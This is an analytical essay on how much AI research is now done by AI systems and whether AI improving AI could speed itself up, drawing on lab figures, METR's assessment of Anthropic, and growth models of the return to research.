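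In 2025 Sutton predicted that systems learning from experience would eventually overtake those built on human knowledge. Training has moved toward learning from experience as the use of reinforcement learning has grown. But the systems that improved quickly all started from human text, so imitation has not been the dead end he expected. Current models still do not keep learning throughout their lives, although he says an agent should. He gave no date for his prediction, so it could still come true.

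Chollet was right that making pretrained models larger would not be enough to solve his puzzles. In March 2026, models without a reasoning stage still did badly even on ARC-AGI-1. His foundation's technical report said in April that the latest reasoning models had limited ability to handle new domains, but within five months one of them was beating the human baseline at unfamiliar games. Chollet's remaining claim is that AI can't yet produce the kind of innovation that changes a whole field.

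**Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules. In 2022 he offered a bet that AI would not manage three of these five tasks by 2029:

- Understand a film.
- Understand a novel.
- Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
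- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- Convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

AI has come close on at least two of the tasks in Marcus's bet. Agents have rebuilt a 16,000-line program, though they could compare their work with the original. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by OpenAI's models, many of them in the proof-checking language Lean. Marcus could still win, but his bet looks much riskier than it did in 2022.

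His complaint about reliability has held up better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but its work did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The evidence for symbolic methods is mixed. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that contained no neural network and cost a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either did alone. Agents built on language models later scored far higher. But Frieder's agents solved the puzzles by writing and testing programs, which are sets of explicit rules. Marcus could fairly describe that as the combination of neural and symbolic methods he asked for, although the networks learned to write the rules instead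 of having them built in.

The usual reply to all four critics is that researchers keep overcoming the obstacles. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists image recognition, Go and fluent conversation as obstacles already overcome. In July 2025 it named long-term memory and consistent planning as current weaknesses, with the video game Pokémon as an example. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

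This record is good evidence that a failure on a particular benchmark rarely lasts, but weaker evidence about continual learning or judgement, because no single game or puzzle measures either. Developers improved the game scores partly by giving models better access to their own past reasoning, which required no new theory of learning. If similar additions let a model master a job over several months, whether to call the result deep learning will matter little for forecasting. If they don't, AGI may require an invention, and past growth in computing is little help in predicting when that would come.

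## How much of AI research is done by AI

A model can do AI research without being an AGI. Much of the work is writing and running programs, which suits current models. A company can also automate some steps of a project while people keep doing the others.

### The steps of a research project

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the work of the company's coding agents into six phases defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them.

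OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its agents produced, even though researchers used agents more for every kind of work in August than in January. That fraction alone is weak evidence that people do the planning, since a plan is much shorter than a program.

There is less evidence on designing experiments. Anthropic tested a related skill, deciding what to do next in the middle of a project. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company showed its models real research sessions up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Opus 4.5 picked a better next step 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test compared the models only with known mistakes,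 and Mythos Preview still failed to improve on them more than a third of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* presents the test as a contest with human judgement, which to be fair would have to include moments when the researcher had chosen well.

Writing code is the most automated step. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code accepted into Anthropic's shared programs, but in September 2026 it wrote over 90%. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to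 make it four times as fast. This task suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because every attempt can be scored by timing the program.

Agents are also good at monitoring experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

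The public evidence on how well AI interprets results mostly concerns a simpler skill, reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can do this when given the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproduction is simpler because the published paper already contains the answer, while a researcher with a new result has to work out whether it comes from the idea or from a bug.

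### The companies' own figures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and those ratings may be too high or rest on too loose a definition of "led." The evidence for growth is more convincing than the 26% figure, because a constant bias would not easily explain such a steep rise.

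OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), a follow-up to the September analysis, estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

For the September analysis, OpenAI used another AI agent to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent doing the task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success had generally risen since January, but people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

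The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Researchers may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the rate. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would make the rate understate the agents' progress.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. But these figures only measure how much AI the researchers use, and an agent can run all night without finding anything useful.

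In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

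In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. AI may have become an important source of improvements just as other sources became less productive, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Or he may have been thinking of progress too recent to appear in the October figures. The index is more useful than his remark for judging the size of any speed-up.

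### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Automating part of a job speeds up the whole job by less than people often expect. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law, which they first used to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

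Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project now takes 55 days, 50 for other work and 5 for coding, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only make it twice as fast. To make the project five times faster, AI would have to speed up 89% of the work tenfold. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. A similar bottleneck may explain how AI could write most of Google DeepMind's code without noticeably speeding up its progress.

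Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same kind of project. In the example, a researcher who finishes projects 1.8 times as fast also writes 1.8 times as much code. But by Anthropic's own count, its contributors merged code between April and June 2026 at eight times their 2021–2024 rate. They must have changed how they work, perhaps by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about each one, or by writing programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

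Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research this represents. He assumed that code and other work each used to take half of a researcher's time, and that output depends on both in this way:

output = √(code × other work)

Under this formula, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output. The result hardly changes if code substitutes for other work somewhat better or worse than the formula implies. If code could not substitute for other work at all, as in Amdahl's example, researchers could not have used more than twice as much code.

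The calculation treats each line of code as equally valuable, which is doubtful. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about twice the output. Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His central estimate for Anthropic's researchers is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

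A company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done still doesn't progress 2.5 times as fast, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that the speed of research is roughly proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

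### Surveys and trials

Asking researchers directly usually produces higher figures. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported getting four times as much done with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if taken literally, this means the company would be equally happy without AI if its employees did four hours of work every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had cited an earlier survey of how staff used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) called the earlier survey's results weak evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

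Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between speed and value. In a survey of engineers and researchers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Someone who uses the saved time for less important tasks gains more in speed than in value. Respondents also thought AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and twofold a year later, though the earlier figure relies on memory.

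Even careful people can misjudge whether AI helps them. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI probably refused most often, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The researchers think AI probably helped developers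 more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but they can't say how much more. The 2025 slowdown is still a good reason to be wary of self-reports, but it is weak evidence about current tools.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether all this has sped up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the assessment free of charge.

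METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

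The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its competitors' scores a poor guide to its real progress.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit another explanation, that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old pace. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and nobody knows how closely faster gains on an index correspond to faster gains in real work.

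Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR could also lose access to AI companies if it criticised the redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

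The assessment nevertheless gave the public a different picture from Anthropic's. In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "about two" would have informed readers better.

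### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. His objection concerns the compute researchers use to test ideas, not the compute used to train the final model. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute both double, research goes twice as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The extra labour alone would have made it only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast,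 so AI accounts for 46% of the gain.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of that part of the gain too. But the distinction between direct and indirect causes matters for future gains, because a company can't keep increasing its experimental compute as easily as it can run better software.

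Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the assessment to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. She argues that their speed-up must be much larger than that of AI progress as a whole. Growth in effective compute comes partly from hardware, which AI has not sped up much, so if overall progress doubles, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. She estimates 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so that making algorithmic research x times as fast requires x² times the labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. She raises this estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

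Cotra's figure is four times Kwa's. Some difference is expected, because Kwa was writing in July about code produced with earlier models and assumed that AI helped only with coding. But Cotra's result also depends heavily on the overall speed-up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware multiplies effective compute by 3.75 a year and algorithms multiply it by 3. If hardware keeps growing at that rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast, which takes about 10 times the labour (the square of 3.2). If the overall pace has risen only 1.4 times, as METR found when it included all developers, algorithms need to improve 1.9 times as fast, which takes about 3.5 times the labour. Any extra compute for experiments would lower both labour estimates.

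Even the higher figure is for people working much faster with AI's help, rather than for AI doing research by itself. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

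## When AI improving AI would speed itself up

If AI took over AI research completely, progress would probably jump to a faster pace. After that it might keep speeding up, hold steady or slow down. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. This happens if better AI adds enough to the research effort to more than offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries as the easy ones run out.

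Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both effects with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two copies. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. The dividing line is at exactly twice as many papers each time, where every doubling lasts two months.

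### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a more general version of this model in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

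growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. This fits the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in these industries has required ever more research.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, L is no longer fixed. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies that the computers can run, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

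A^(λ−β)

This rises with A only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the return to research, the number of doublings of efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative research effort. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes one unit of time.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
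|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.87 | 13.9 |

After ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by about a thousand, the three cases look very different. But the first two doublings take 1.93 units at r = 1.2 and 2.07 at r = 0.8, so a company at the start of an explosion would have trouble telling whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

At r = 1.2, the model reaches infinite efficiency after about 15 units of time. This is impossible, because no program can do a top expert's work on a pocket calculator. r has to fall as software approaches whatever limits exist, so an explosion in this sense is a period of acceleration that eventually ends.

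Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold within a year. Premise 3 of the argument for superintelligence, that automated research speeds up progress enough to matter, could therefore be true even if the acceleration never sustained itself.

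### What past research suggests about r

The same relationship should hold when people do the research, so past data can provide an estimate of r. Over a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every year, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

Forethought collected estimates of this kind for several areas of computing. Most of them measure effort by the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision.

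| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1.1 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the one for chess is below 1 and several of the ranges include 1. The figures for AI mostly measure reductions in the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so they leave out better prompting and tools, and the extra research that a more capable model can do. Allowing for these, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4.

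It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more experiments every year and look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before. With fixed hardware they would lose both advantages. This correction matters more than any single row in the table, because the threshold was at the bottom of the range and is now well inside it.

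Ho and Whitfill doubt that such data can settle whether r is above 1, even though their own estimate for language models favours an explosion more than any other estimate for AI. Their first measure of research effort, the number of papers on language processing, leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the shortcuts between layers in transformers, which came from computer vision. Their other measure, the staff and computing of a single company, leaves out what the company learned from universities. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher than their estimates. They also had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

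The model may be wrong as well. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would involve growth of many orders of magnitude within a few years. His equation allows a million researchers to finish in minutes work that would really take weeks, because they would have to wait for experiments. The model also treats making AI smarter as equivalent to running more copies of it, although any number of copies of GPT-2 would be of little use to a laboratory.

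Ho and Whitfill also point out that their estimates treat research effort as a mixture of labour and compute, but automation would increase only the labour if compute stays fixed. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If labour contributes only the remaining third, the language-model estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. They would prefer experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

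### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what would happen after full automation if compute stayed fixed. The results depend mainly on how much automation speeds up research at the start, on r, and on how far software can still improve.

Forethought's simulation starts when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour, but many of the systems would duplicate each other's work, and they would have no extra compute for experiments. In a simple growth model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8. Together they speed it up about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Forethought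 used a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

**The return to research.** The median for r is 1.2. It comes from the earlier estimate for computer vision, after five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
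| Progress in the stages after pretraining (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware to design new algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but each is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The first doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the other adjustments would give an r of about 0.6. Forethought allows for such errors by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. But that 60% is the share of the chosen range that lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects the choice of range as much as the evidence.

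**The room for improvement.** Forethought assumes that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations, about 10,000 times as many as it estimates a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. It then guesses how much better than the brain a learning system could be, for instance by learning from better data for longer. Combining the two, software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient as it was at the start. The upper figure far exceeds any gain researchers have measured, and Forethought calls the room for improvement its most uncertain input.

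In the simulation, r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings. If efficiency can improve 10¹¹-fold, the middle estimate, self-sustaining acceleration would end after roughly 70-fold growth, although progress would continue at a declining rate. The acceleration would also be gentle. At the median settings, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before.

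Forethought ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, AI progressed at least as much in one year as it would in three years at the recent pace. In about 20%, it made at least ten years' worth of progress in one year. These figures count progress from all sources. Forethought assumes that software has recently provided half of that progress, so three years of total progress require six years' worth of software progress.

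The first result therefore depends less on an explosion than it appears to. At the median initial speed-up of 8, one year without further acceleration would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall, so AI would pass the three-year mark even if r were exactly 1. Passing the ten-year mark takes 20 years of software progress in one year, which requires either a very large initial speed-up or substantial acceleration afterwards. The 60% estimate thus depends mostly on the initial speed-up, and r matters mainly for the 20% estimate.

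### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Forethought's simulation starts with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough with AI that does only part of the research. They follow an improvement around a loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research makes algorithms more efficient. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

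return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gains about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of effective compute. For the return to research they use 1, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have been tripling each year. The condition becomes

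1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per index point) > 1

The last factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. If efficiency rises by 1%, the index rises by 0.065 points, and at 15% per point, research effort rises by about 1%. With a return of 1, the extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 1%, matching the original gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

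To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assume AI did little for research productivity when 3.7 Sonnet came out, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

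Multiplying the numbers around the loop gives about 0.56, so each improvement leads to a further one just over half as large. If the other research inputs keep growing at a constant rate, the model implies that this feedback would still eventually make algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as they would without it. Progress would then be steady, but it would slow down if the other inputs stopped growing.

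Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives a similar threshold. He calls the strength of the loop a "recursive reproduction number", by analogy with the number of people one infected person infects. He adds that companies may pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. For example, a gain at either of two companies might lead to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other, which copies the idea or hires the people behind it. If both start with a gain of 1, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round. Measurements at a single company could therefore miss that the industry as a whole is accelerating.

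### How far the calibration can be trusted

The gain in research effort per index point is the least well supported number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for it and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Researchers reported how much AI helped them with their work, but the formula needs the effect on total research effort, which also includes compute. If the true gain was twofold, research effort rose by only 4% per index point.

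But 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, and the latest models probably help more per point than earlier ones did. If the first doubling of productivity took 11 of the 16 points and the second took only five, the recent gain would be 14% per point, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

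Uncertainty about the return to research is enough on its own to reverse the result. The calculation uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Ho's more recent best guess was tenfold. If research effort still triples, his figure makes the return 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023 is only 2.1-fold a year, which makes the return 0.68 and the threshold 23%.

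Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the company's research spending goes to this use. Including it would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

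The figure of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it depends on algorithmic improvements working equally well at every scale of training. Evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale casts doubt on this.

The index also matters less than the particular abilities that improve algorithms. AI might get steadily better at speeding up programs while its judgement about what to study hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would help with mathematics and software, but it would produce ASI only if it led to systems that could also do virtually all other intellectual work.

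The main calculation leaves out the feedback through money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this can add to the feedback through algorithms. The two combined could exceed 1 even if neither did alone. But the feedback through money is slower because companies need time to build data centres.

### More tasks or cheaper work

A growth model that treats research labour as a single quantity implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The growth model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that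 a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

Acceleration can sustain itself only if AI both becomes cheaper to run and takes over new tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If it only takes over more tasks, the same compute has to cover more work, and the supply of automated labour doesn't grow. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and the smaller return determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

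For efficiency, the return has the same form as r. Tadepalli pools several estimates and concludes that the compute needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that gives

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

His main source for the first number is the fall in the price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. These data cover few models and less than two years.

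The return for capability depends on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the growth in horizons that came from software rather than from more compute, which is less than half of the total. He also adjusts for how well finishing more of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. This gives a return of about 3.45, far above the threshold.

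That number is more doubtful than the first. If each doubling removed 60% of the remaining work, five doublings would leave people only 1% of it. Five doublings would take 18 months at the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026. But the newest models that METR tested still failed to design a useful evaluation. If a lasting share of research depends on that kind of judgement, longer horizons will not automate it at the rate Tadepalli assumes.

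Tadepalli's inputs were uncertain, so he tried 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the combinations, only the return for capability in 37%, and only the return for efficiency in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

The return for efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80% of the combinations. An explosion never happened in the fifth of combinations with the slowest progress in efficiency, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Companies could measure this rate by regularly recording how much compute their models need for the same set of research tasks.

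Cheaper AI labour helps only if more of it leads to more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agent's first improvements cost less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that running more of the same AI soon stops helping, though the experiment was a single run on a program that many people had already optimised.

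Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments and treats any superhuman skill at choosing research directions as greater efficiency on an existing task. It describes a company that still needs some people, so it can't show what would happen if AI research were fully automated.

### Evidence that automation is near

The central estimates for the return to research are 1.2 in Forethought's simulation, 1 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and 1.07 for efficiency in Tadepalli's model. These estimates are not independent, because they draw on some of the same studies. They are close to 1 partly because the leading companies' research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing two- to threefold a year. With errors this large, all three estimates are compatible with either outcome.

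METR provided some further evidence in November 2026, when it found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra notes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about the speed of automation and stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck.

Burtsev's model shows why compounding needs evidence beyond fast progress, which can come from more compute or researchers while the feedback stays weak. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary improvement at first. The time needed to develop a new AI model limits how quickly the gains can multiply. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between generations, a gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.44 a year.

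Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will keep accelerating once it does. Davidson, who co-wrote both Forethought reports, says the findings strongly support the first, because AI is already better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He thinks they support the second only moderately, and explains why by going through the feedback step by step.

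- **From more capable AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the capabilities index led to a large increase in labour. Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he did before.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress roughly doubled although, by his account, compute had not started growing faster. He thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of compute cancels nearly all the benefit of extra labour, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.
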